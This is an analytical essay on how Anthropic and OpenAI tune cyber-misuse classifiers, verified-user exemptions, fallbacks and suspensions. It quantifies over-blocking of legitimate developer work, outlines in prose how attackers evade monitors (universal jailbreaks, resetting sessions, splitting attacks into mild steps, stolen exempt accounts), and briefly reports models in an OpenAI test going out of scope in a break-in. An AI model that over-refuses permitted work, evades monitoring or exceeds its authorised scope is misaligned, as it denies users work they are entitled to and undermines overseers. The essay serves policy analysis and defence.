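Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. It also says that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Anthropic's definition of false positives may partly explain how a wider margin could come with fewer of them. In June, Anthropic called the benign requests that its margin blocked "false positives". In September, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic blocks the margin on purpose, so under the September definition a wider margin need not add false positives, even if it blocks harmless requests from more people.

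Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", which means with the 9 June classifier rather than the stricter 30 June version. Users who had been working with Fable 5 over the summer should therefore have seen a bigger improvement than this comparison shows.

There is better evidence that the classifiers improved on defensive work. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked much less of the defensive coding sample than Fable 5's, although more than Opus 5's. It also saturated Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so that test can't show what a still wider margin would add. Any benefit would have to come from stopping attacks outside the test, such as new jailbreaks. That is plausible, but Anthropic can more easily measure how much legitimate work the extra margin blocks than how many attacks it stops.

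According to the system card, the company gave extra weight to long-running agent tasks when it built its harmful training examples, because these tasks enable widespread abuse. A classifier trained this way may be better at recognising an attack that develops over many runs. It could also learn to treat long sessions as suspicious, unless the training data includes enough long sessions of ordinary debugging.

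According to Anthropic's support page for its later models, including September's Opus 5.5, no user needs verification to review code for security, model threats, patch known issues, triage alerts or find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Anthropic also warns there that its classifiers may interrupt other work, such as validating exploits or analysing malware. Its policy for Fable 5 classed malware reverse engineering as benign, so either Anthropic has since become stricter about malware, or it is warning analysts about false positives it hasn't managed to remove.

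### What the published rates count

Anthropic's intervention rates range from under 5% to 42% for the same model, mostly because they measure different things.

| Model | Published rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Live sessions with at least one fallback |
| Fable 5 | 20.9% | Attempts at Terminal-Bench coding tasks in which a safeguard refused a request |
| Fable 5 | 42% | Model calls flagged on FrontierBench, a harder successor test |
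| Fable 5 | 26% | FrontierBench attempts with a flagged call |
| Opus 5 | 5% | Model calls flagged on FrontierBench |
| Opus 5 | 4% | FrontierBench attempts with a flagged call |

The first rate comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, which means fewer than 50,000 per million had one. These fallbacks cover biology as well as cybersecurity and include correct interventions as well as errors. Still, if nearly all users are legitimate, most of the fallbacks must have affected legitimate users, some of whom were doing work that the policy forbids. The figure predates the stricter classifier of 30 June.

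Digital Applied (2026) takes the Terminal-Bench rate from the Fable 5 system card, and the FrontierBench rates are in the Opus 5 card. FrontierBench has 74 tasks and emphasizes science and engineering problems such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic ran each task five times. The rates cover Anthropic's safety classifiers in general, so they aren't error rates for the cyber classifier alone. Nobody was attacking anything in these runs, but some tasks may have involved biology that the safeguards deliberately target.

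For Fable 5 on FrontierBench, 42% of calls were flagged, but these calls occurred in only 26% of attempts. Those attempts therefore contained at least 42% of all calls and averaged at least twice as many calls as attempts without a flag. Long attempts may have more chances to trigger a classifier, or a flag may lead to extra calls. In either case, the interventions were concentrated in longer attempts, where a developer has more to lose from an interruption.

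Opus 5 had 88% fewer flagged calls and 85% fewer affected attempts than Fable 5. This is close to Anthropic's forecast of 85% fewer interventions, but the benchmark is science-heavy and not a sample of ordinary programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no safety classifiers on the same tasks, so a capable model can do this work under safeguards that never interrupt it. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have missed more attacks.

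False flags also affected the results. Fable 5 solved 33.7% of the FrontierBench tasks in Anthropic's runs, compared with 18.7% for Opus 4.8, which took over after a flag. If the flagged attempts succeeded at Opus 4.8's rate and were no harder than the rest, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by around five percentage points, from about 39% without the fallbacks. The actual drop could be larger or smaller, because Opus 4.8 took over partway through the flagged attempts, which were unusually long.

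Such effects are easy to miss because, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. A company that compares models on its own code could make the same mistake.

A low overall rate can also hide a high rate for a few customers. Fable 5 launched with a separate safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of it would be affected. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower the share. Anthropic gives no similar breakdown for its cyber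 classifiers, but they could also affect a large share of a specialist security firm's traffic.

### OpenAI's preference for recall

OpenAI made a similar choice to Anthropic's but published different numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the two-tier monitor that the company later also used with Astra. OpenAI set the first tier, which picks out cybersecurity content, to catch at least 90% of it. The second tier then judges whether a prompt or response is high-risk or harmful. On a test of difficult cases, it performed as follows.

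| What the second tier judged | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Roughly three of every four responses the monitor flagged in this test were not dangerous under OpenAI's taxonomy. OpenAI says it favoured catching dangerous exchanges over precision, and that its safeguards will sometimes prevent low-risk use as a result. OpenAI doesn't describe a separate band of requests to block, as Anthropic does with its safety margin, but its choice likewise makes more of the errors fall on legitimate users.

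The test doesn't show how often the monitor flags ordinary users, because OpenAI built it from jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed and from borderline cases. Experts then labelled the examples by hand. OpenAI doesn't report what share were dangerous, but the published figures imply it was at most 26%. For every 100 dangerous responses, the monitor caught about 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 acceptable ones, so the test must have contained at least that many acceptable responses. If the true share was 10%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the acceptable responses.

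Dangerous responses are much rarer in live traffic than in the test, which lowers precision, but most acceptable responses are also much easier to recognise, which raises it. Both effects could be large, and the test can't show which is larger. The figures are from February, and OpenAI may have changed the monitor since.

Favouring recall didn't stop determined testers. In one exercise, hired attackers found six prompts that worked as universal jailbreaks against the monitor. In another, they found 132 confirmed cases that it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives can delay the detection of real attackers by filling the review queue. A lower threshold can therefore weaken enforcement if the provider doesn't add enough reviewers, even though it raises the classifier's detection rate.

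### The July rollback in Codex

According to Vaughan's post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, on a personal blog about Codex, OpenAI released a version of the tool on 9 July 2026 with a new prompt for its automatic reviewer. The reviewer began to mistake ordinary uploads of code to a private repository for data theft, the publishing of software packages for a supply-chain attack, and routine replacement of passwords and keys for credential theft. On 13 July OpenAI released a version that restored the old policy. Vaughan quotes its release note as describing the rollback of "a prompting regression".

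That quotation supports the claim that OpenAI reversed the change, but not the list of wrongly blocked actions, for which Vaughan is the only source here. The post calls the false-positive rate catastrophic but gives no number.

This reviewer appears to be separate from the classifier that flags users for cybersecurity risk, though the post also treats it as part of that classifier. The reviewer approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, much like Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier looks for users who may be misusing the model. A blocked upload therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer was suspected of hacking.

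Even so, the episode shows a risk for misuse monitors that rely on instructions to a language model. Rewriting an instruction can change which actions are blocked without changing any numerical threshold, so the provider can't calculate in advance how many more people it will affect. But the provider can run the old and new instructions on the same set of ordinary actions before release and count how many decisions change. Code uploads are so common that even a small test set should have included some.

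Complaints about the cyber classifier continued after the rollback. Vaughan writes in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that false positives were still a problem after a Codex release on 5 August, citing reports about words such as "token", "secrets" and "scan". Some users said that one flag affected later, unrelated sessions on the same account, and that logging out didn't clear it. Restoring the reviewer's old instructions wouldn't have helped these users, because their warnings came from the classifier.

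## Exemptions for verified users

An exemption is a looser set of safeguards that a provider grants in advance to a person or organisation it has verified. Verification supplies part of the information missing from a coding session, namely who is asking and under what authority. A penetration tester and a criminal who run the same exploit still look the same in the session, but the control can treat them differently because the tester has passed a check outside it.

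How much an exemption programme helps depends on how much more often honest professionals hold exemptions than attackers do. Suppose 60% of security professionals' sessions and 5% of attacks run under exempt accounts (both figures are invented). If both groups run the same exploit, learning that the account is exempt cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 12. Learning that it isn't exempt raises the odds by a factor of about 2.4, because 95% of attacks but only 40% of the professionals' sessions come from such accounts. The programme therefore makes professionals who haven't joined look more suspicious than before.

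Verification also establishes less than a signed contract would, because a provider verifies an account once or occasionally, while the owner of a server authorises each test separately. Anthropic asks companies' own testing teams to confirm in their applications that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but it doesn't describe any check of the individual target during a session. An exemption changes which requests and exchanges the existing classifiers block for a particular account, but it doesn't create a loop-level control.

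### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level, which covered Opus and Sonnet models and lifted blocks only on high-risk dual-use work, not on prohibited uses. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos models to a group of organisations that secure critical software. In October 2026 Anthropic combined the two into one programme with three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). The table follows Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

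| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
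| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID to be verified and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must prove that the company runs a serious security programme and name the team's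 leader.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the project's existing members move to this tier.

Approval for a tier covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in other companies' systems under published rules. A penetration testing firm mostly works on its clients' systems, so it needs a second approval for external use. Usually this means registering a managed service, where the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only results that staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these registrations within about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers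 prompt the model themselves.

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. The main exception is for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models. These organisations can use the programme internally with zero retention.

Organisations with Defense Access must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the secret strings that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant authentication, which a fake login page can't capture, and no longer allows static or long-lived keys. It recommends that the customer's own systems confirm each program's identity instead. Red Team organisations must also use devices they control, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent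 about whether Red Team organisations can use API keys, since the list of requirements allows seven-day keys but the setup instructions require administrators to turn keys off.

Anthropic tested how the tiers change what Claude Opus 5.5 can do on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. According to Help Net Security, the model attempted each operation five times.

| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
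|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, so Red Team users lost practically nothing. Because each trial takes many steps, this is better evidence about interruptions to an execution feedback loop than an error rate per request would be. But the test is small, and even if all 50 trials were independent, zero blocks would be compatible with a true block rate of about 6% per trial.

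The Defense result doesn't measure false positives, because that tier doesn't cover simulated attacks. Anthropic would need to test incident response and malware analysis to show how often Defense users still get blocked.

The Red Team operations would be attacks without the target owner's consent, and a thief running them from a stolen Red Team account would also have met no real-time blocks. Catching that thief would depend on monitoring that doesn't block, such as a later review of the retained data.

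### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Its Blue level covers defensive work, much like Defense Access, and its Red level adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says a few may get Red as an exception.

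Anthropic offers its strongest models at every tier, including Mythos models for an individual with Defense Access, and varies only the safeguards. OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards by tier.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
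| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A malware analyst with Blue approval who switches to Astra faces the same safeguards as an unverified user. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

OpenAI's internal tests suggest that Blue barely helps with offensive work. The tests used requests such as developing exploit chains and bypassing login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with standard safeguards and 2% under Blue, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Under Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for security work, so an exemption alone doesn't explain the higher figures.

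After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the toggle in the Codex app is off by default. This is a sensible precaution because most of a security professional's requests don't need looser safeguards, and the agent's mistakes do less damage under stricter ones. However, approved users who forget to turn on the toggle can still be blocked.

### A worked example

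Consider a month with 1,000,000 legitimate sessions and 100 attacks, of which the control catches 90 (all numbers in this example are invented). Security professionals run 20,000 of the legitimate sessions, and the control wrongly flags 30% of them. It flags only 0.1% of everyone else's. The number of false positives is

$$20{,}000 \times 0.30 + 980{,}000 \times 0.001 = 6{,}980$$

The provider then exempts accounts that run 60% of the professionals' sessions, and the false-positive rate for those sessions falls to 3%. The total becomes

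$$12{,}000 \times 0.03 + 8{,}000 \times 0.30 + 980{,}000 \times 0.001 = 3{,}740$$

But five of the 100 attacks now run under exempt accounts, where the control catches only 20%. It still catches 90% of the other 95. The expected number of missed attacks rises from 10 to

$$5 \times 0.80 + 95 \times 0.10 = 13.5$$

The provider has avoided 3,240 false positives and accepted 3.5 more missed attacks, or about 926 false positives avoided for each additional miss. Under the cost rule for thresholds, this is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than 926 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. If a wrongful flag costs a team 1,000 dollars in lost work, the programme is worthwhile when a missed attack costs 10,000 dollars, but not when it costs 10 million.

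More generally, let $n$ be the number of legitimate sessions under exempt accounts and $a$ the number of attacks under them. If the exemption lowers the false-positive rate per session from $F$ to $F'$ and the detection rate from $D$ to $D'$, the number of false positives avoided per extra missed attack is

$$R = \frac{n(F - F')}{a(D - D')}$$

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | False positives avoided | Extra missed attacks | $R$ |
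|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,240 | 3.5 | 926 |
| 1 attack uses an exempt account, not 5 | 3,240 | 0.7 | 4,629 |
| 20 attacks use exempt accounts | 3,240 | 14 | 231 |
| The control catches 60% of attacks under exempt accounts | 3,240 | 1.5 | 2,160 |
| The exemption lowers the professionals' rate only to 15% | 1,800 | 3.5 | 514 |
| The professionals' rate was only 5% to begin with | 240 | 3.5 | 69 |

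Exemptions are most useful when the default control often flags legitimate professionals. If it flagged them only 5% of the time, an exemption programme would give attackers the same opportunity but spare far fewer professionals, and the provider might do better without one.

The average can also hide a decision to expand the exemption too far. Suppose the provider asks for less evidence, so that exempt accounts cover 80% of the professionals' sessions but also 15 of the attacks. The whole programme still avoids about 411 false positives per extra miss. But the expansion itself avoids only 1,080 more false positives and adds seven misses, which is about 154 false positives avoided per extra miss. This is an argument for tiers, which let a provider ask for little evidence where an impostor gains little.

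This calculation treats every missed attack as equally harmful. An attacker with an exempt account can use a strong model with few interruptions, so the 3.5 extra misses may do more harm than the original ten. Wrongful flags also vary in harm, because some delay the repair of serious flaws.

### How attackers get in

Providers can do more about the number of attacks from exempt accounts than about any other input, but neither company gives an estimate of that number in its help pages. Attackers could get exempt access by stealing an account, by already working for an approved organisation, or by applying under false pretences.

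Someone who steals a verified user's account also gets the exemption, which is why there are rules on keys and logins. A key that leaks at a random point in its life stays useful for 3.5 days on average if it lasts seven days, and for about six months if it lasts a year. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage but don't prevent it, because a few days may be enough for an attack. OpenAI requires individual Blue users to have a physical security key, which a remote attacker can't copy, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also restricts which internet addresses an organisation's requests can come from.

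These rules can also hurt honest users. OpenAI warns that someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Recovery with a valid key takes at least 48 hours, which is a long wait for an incident responder dealing with an active intrusion.

Insiders can log in properly, so limiting the number of users helps more than better keys, which don't stop them. If each approved user had a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the access (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one case would be about 2.5% in an organisation with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 63% with 1,000. Defense Access has no default limit and covers every user on a Team plan, so its tighter safeguards have to make up for the lack of a limit. Anthropic lets Red Team organisations add only members of the team named in the application.

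Monitoring is the main check on users who already have an exemption. In the worked example, exempt sessions contain one attack for every 2,400 legitimate sessions, compared with one for every 10,400 elsewhere. A provider therefore has reason to watch exempt sessions more closely even while it blocks them less. Data retention makes human review of these sessions possible. A monitor that flagged 1% of them would produce about 120 cases a month, which a small team could read, compared with about 10,000 at the same rate across the whole service.

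To catch false applications, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence should match the applicant's. A criminal could still buy a dormant company with an old registration, though finding two certified testers and a recent client reference would be harder. Unsuccessful applicants can apply again after seven days, which helps honest applicants with poor paperwork but also gives dishonest ones more chances.

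The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited some of these users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. It does not say whether any of the affected users had misused their access.

Clients are another possible weak point, since a client could ask an approved firm to test a system that the client doesn't own. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that keeps the models with approved security firms. Depending on the work, its safeguards can include identity checks, defined scopes for tests, logging and human oversight. A defined scope is the closest either company's programme comes to the missing authorisation, because it names what the firm may attack.

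Verifying the user doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the approved scope. Business Standard reports that the models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face were running with reduced cyber refusals in OpenAI's own tests. No outside attacker had obtained an exemption in that case. Limits on outgoing network traffic, which Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, address both this risk and theft by a person.

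### Blocks after approval

Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse, and classifiers may block, work that a user's tier allows. OpenAI likewise distinguishes system-level messages, which can block, slow or reroute a request, from cases where the model declines. Some safeguards can apply even under Daybreak Red, for instance when a request looks offensive or too ambiguous.

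Once a tester has Red Team approval, blocking their authorised penetration test is a mistake by the provider's own standard too. Verification therefore means the provider must count more kinds of blocks as errors, though it should also make such errors less frequent.

Professionals would notice even the 3% false-positive rate in the worked example. If the errors were independent, someone who runs 20 sessions a month would have about a 46% chance of at least one wrongful flag that month. At the original 30% rate, at least one would be almost certain.

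Some blocks result from how access is administered, not from suspected misuse. Anthropic's approval applies to one organisation, so it doesn't cover an employee's personal account, and on most products an administrator has to assign the access before it works. In Claude's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit on Red Team and Specialized users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, so a firm with a limit of 75 could interrupt everyone's access by adding one more person. Escalating a wrong block is a separate process from applying for access.

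### Who is left out

The programmes do little for developers who don't think of their work as security. In the worked example, these developers account for 980 false positives both before and after the exemption. The user whose agent was flashing firmware onto circuit boards probably wouldn't have looked for a cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic tells customers that they don't need one for everyday secure development. An organisation with Defense Access can extend it to developers who do "security-adjacent work", but someone has to recognise the work as security-adjacent before the block happens.

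Anthropic offers its programme only on paid plans. OpenAI requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan and excludes anyone under 18. These rules particularly affect students. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but a student who wants help with a lab exercise on writing exploits would need more than Defense Access.

Independent researchers can verify their identity and still not get offensive tools. Anthropic limits individuals, including bug bounty hunters, to Defense Access, and OpenAI generally limits them to Blue. A bug bounty hunter may need a working exploit to persuade a company that a flaw is serious. Defense Access allows users to validate vulnerabilities, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, and the two activities may be hard to tell apart in practice. A researcher could register a company, but a one-person firm without an accreditation or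 a CVE credit in its own name would not meet the requirement for two certified testers.

Limiting exemptions to people with employers may be reasonable. A lone researcher has no employer to run background checks, control devices or notice misuse, and an attacker can pose as a lone researcher more easily than as an established firm. But two people with the same skills and the same permission from a system's owner then get different tools because only one of them has an employer.

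Data retention requirements exclude others, such as a testing firm that has promised a client that no outside company will store details of the client's vulnerabilities, because a record of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until then, a firm without an existing exemption has to break such a promise or stay out of the programme. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, so customers have to arrange that separately.

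An honest firm's location and customers can also count against it, whatever its record. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three reasons for caution: the local legal environment, the risk that someone could compel access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

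### Do exemptions make the default stricter?

One objection to these programmes is that they let providers tighten safeguards for everyone else. Once the customers who make the best-informed complaints can bypass the classifier, the provider has less reason to fix it and can answer each new complaint with a link to the application form.

Exempting verified users gives the provider an incentive to be stricter with everyone else. In the worked example, the provider could bring missed attacks back down to 10 by catching about 94% of attacks from ordinary accounts instead of 90%, which would probably require a lower threshold. If that raised the false-positive rate for ordinary developers from 0.1% to about 0.43% of sessions, the extra errors would cancel the entire benefit of the exemption. A developer who is wrongly flagged once in 230 sessions may not complain, and has no exemption to apply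 for. Stricter treatment also has a statistical justification, since security work from an unverified account becomes more suspicious once most professionals have left that group.

Some of what Anthropic has published fits the objection. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that defenders also need access to powerful capabilities. Incident response and malware analysis, which the Fable 5 policy treated as largely benign, are now among the listed uses of Defense Access, though this doesn't prove that the default safeguards block them.

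The timing fits less well with the idea that a strict default depends on a broad exemption. Anthropic gave Fable 5 its wide safety margin when the verification programme covered only Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* shows that the company was preparing to enlarge the programme over the summer, but in the same period it loosened the default for vulnerability searches in source code.

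The evidence doesn't establish that exemptions for verified users have made ordinary developers worse off. A fall in total false positives wouldn't rule it out, because the total could drop as verified professionals get fewer flags even if the rate for everyone else rose. To check, a provider could take its default classifiers from before and after expanding exemptions and run both on the same sample of ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic made a similar comparison between Opus 5's classifier and Fable 5's on defensive work.

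## Fallbacks, blocks, suspensions and appeals

Most developers have no exemption, and even approved professionals are sometimes blocked. The harm from a wrongful flag depends on how the provider responds. Responses range from answering once with a weaker model to cutting off a whole company for a week. Suppose a developer's agent has spent an hour on a failing test for a login server when a request classifier flags its next request.

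### Fallback to a weaker model

On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, a cyber flag often leads to a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the software sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The agent keeps working, so the developer may lose only some quality. But the conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the developer switches back, so after one flag early in an overnight run, the weaker model can end up doing the rest of the work. Switching back may not last, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

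Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber request that it blocks before the model has written anything. If the block comes midway through an answer, the developer pays for the input and the text already written, and then for the fallback answer at the weaker model's price.

An attacker switched from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 loses the extra capability of Opus 5, plus whatever Opus 4.8's own safeguards block. The capability gap can be large. In the Firefox tests described earlier, with safeguards off, Opus 5 produced about six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8. But the switch by itself doesn't prevent an attacker from completing a task that both models can do.

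*Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a milder response, in which OpenAI runs another automated check before it returns the answer. If the answer passes, the user is only delayed. OpenAI says a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has violated its policies.

### Blocks that outlast the request

Customers who call Claude from their own software through the API get a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have configured a fallback. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that refusals arrive with the same status code as successful answers, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss them. An unattended agent could therefore stop without triggering an alert.

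If the developer's last message caused the flag, she can quickly reword it. A log file that the agent read earlier causes more trouble because every later request includes it, so the whole session gets stuck even though the classifier evaluates one request at a time. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue.

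An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of 200 steps adds text with a 0.1% chance of wrongly triggering the classifier. If each flag affected only its own request, an average session would contain 0.2 blocked requests. If the text stays in the conversation and the agent keeps trying, the average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{200}\left(1-0.999^{\,j}\right) \approx 18.8$$

That is 94 times as many, from a classifier with the same error rate on new text.

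Clearing the history ends the block but also deletes the agent's record of which fixes it has tried. The developer can't ask the blocked model for a summary first, because that request would also contain the flagged text. She has to write one herself or get it from another model. Security researchers told PiunikaWeb they had to restart whole sessions this way, and one called it "absolutely obnoxious".

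An attacker also has to start again, but one who keeps notes in a file loses little. A new session could even help him, because a monitor that adds up suspicion within a session would reset to zero. Only a control that tracks activity across the account would connect the two sessions.

### Pausing for a person

Users of Claude's apps can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. This suits a developer who cares which model writes her code, but if an agent pauses overnight, it does no work until she returns.

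OpenAI advises companies whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope of the work. Their software should refuse unauthorised calls and wait for a person to approve ambiguous or high-risk changes. If nobody is available to review a call, it shouldn't run.

This check operates inside the execution feedback loop, although it judges one action at a time. Its main advantage is that the approver works for the customer and may have the signed contract for the test, so she can supply the information about authorisation that a provider's classifier lacks. As an invented example, if 2% of 200 calls need approval and each approval takes five minutes, the session loses 20 minutes, which a testing firm might well accept.

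But the pause is useless against an attacker who approves his own agent's actions. It can stop an agent that goes outside its scope, or an employee who misuses the firm's access, if someone else approves the actions.

### Who loses access

A suspension stops the attacker from trying again from the same account. It also does the most harm to a developer who did nothing wrong, and it can affect people who never used the tool for security work.

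OpenAI's API rules allow it to temporarily suspend a whole organisation that hasn't assigned each end user a stable code, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. If the organisation uses these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend just the affected user, after human review and warnings. OpenAI doesn't mention review or warnings for suspensions of whole organisations.

If a company sells a coding tool to 5,000 people and one of them is an attacker, suspending the whole organisation also cuts off the other 4,999. Labels let OpenAI suspend only the attacker, but he may open another account with the company. OpenAI's general guidance, *Safety checks*, therefore asks customers to prevent blocked users from doing this, which makes customers responsible for some of the enforcement that protects innocent users.

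They could also keep large organisations from being suspended because many developers' false flags add up. Suppose that each of 200 developers wrongly triggers an average of 0.1 flags a week, and that the provider suspends anyone with ten flags in a week (these figures are also invented). The organisation would average 20 flags a week and reach the limit in about 99.5% of weeks, while a single developer would almost never reach it. A provider can avoid this by raising the limit for larger customers, but OpenAI doesn't say in its rules whether it does. Anthropic also warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, so the same problem could arise there.

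For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes after an answer has begun. These customers can still lose access for one user or the whole organisation if enough suspicious activity accumulates.

In *Safety checks*, which currently concerns suspicious biological and chemical activity, OpenAI says that it completely blocks an identifier after a high-confidence violation and cannot currently unblock it. Its cyber rules describe temporary suspensions instead. A chemist blocked by mistake, despite that high confidence, therefore seems worse off than a programmer suspended by mistake.

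### From account checks to request checks

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, affected accounts could regain access to the model by joining OpenAI's verification programme. The company acknowledged that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases".

For an ordinary developer, request-level checks would be a large improvement over account-level restrictions. If she sends 200 requests and the classifier wrongly flags the tenth, an account-level restriction can affect the remaining 190 and her work the next day. A request-level check affects only the tenth, unless the flagged text stays in the conversation, where it may cause later requests to be flagged too.

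Request-level checks would also benefit attackers. If a check flags 20 of an attacker's 200 requests, he still gets 180 answers from the stronger model and learns which wording works. The check also can't detect an attack divided into mild steps. Moving to request-level checks therefore reduces the harm from each false positive, but makes the control less able to respond to a pattern in the execution feedback loop.

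Some account-level measures remained. OpenAI's API rules for its newer cyber models still include suspensions, and OpenAI warned in an earlier version of its help page on additional checks that feedback "does not immediately remove account-level checks". The August complaints Vaughan collected about one flag affecting unrelated Codex sessions also suggest that some checks still applied to the whole account. This is consistent with OpenAI's plan, which applied only to "most cases".

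A provider could use an account's history to judge a request, then restrict only that request rather than the whole account. Anthropic says it is working on something similar for Opus 5 and 5.5, by factoring account trust signals into its safeguards. A developer with a long harmless record could then get the benefit of the doubt. But new users have no record, and someone who steals an old account inherits its good record.

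### Safeguards the user can't see

All of these responses depend on the user finding out about the flag. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with visible safeguards for cybersecurity but a hidden one against helping to develop frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. The hidden safeguard kept users on Fable 5 but weakened its answers without notice. Its methods included modifying the prompt and adding steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by Interconnects. The argument in the dispute that followed applies to any misuse control, although the dispute wasn't about hacking.

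Anthropic explained why it chose a hidden safeguard over a visible one in a statement from its ClaudeDevs account on 11 June. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes most of the statement.

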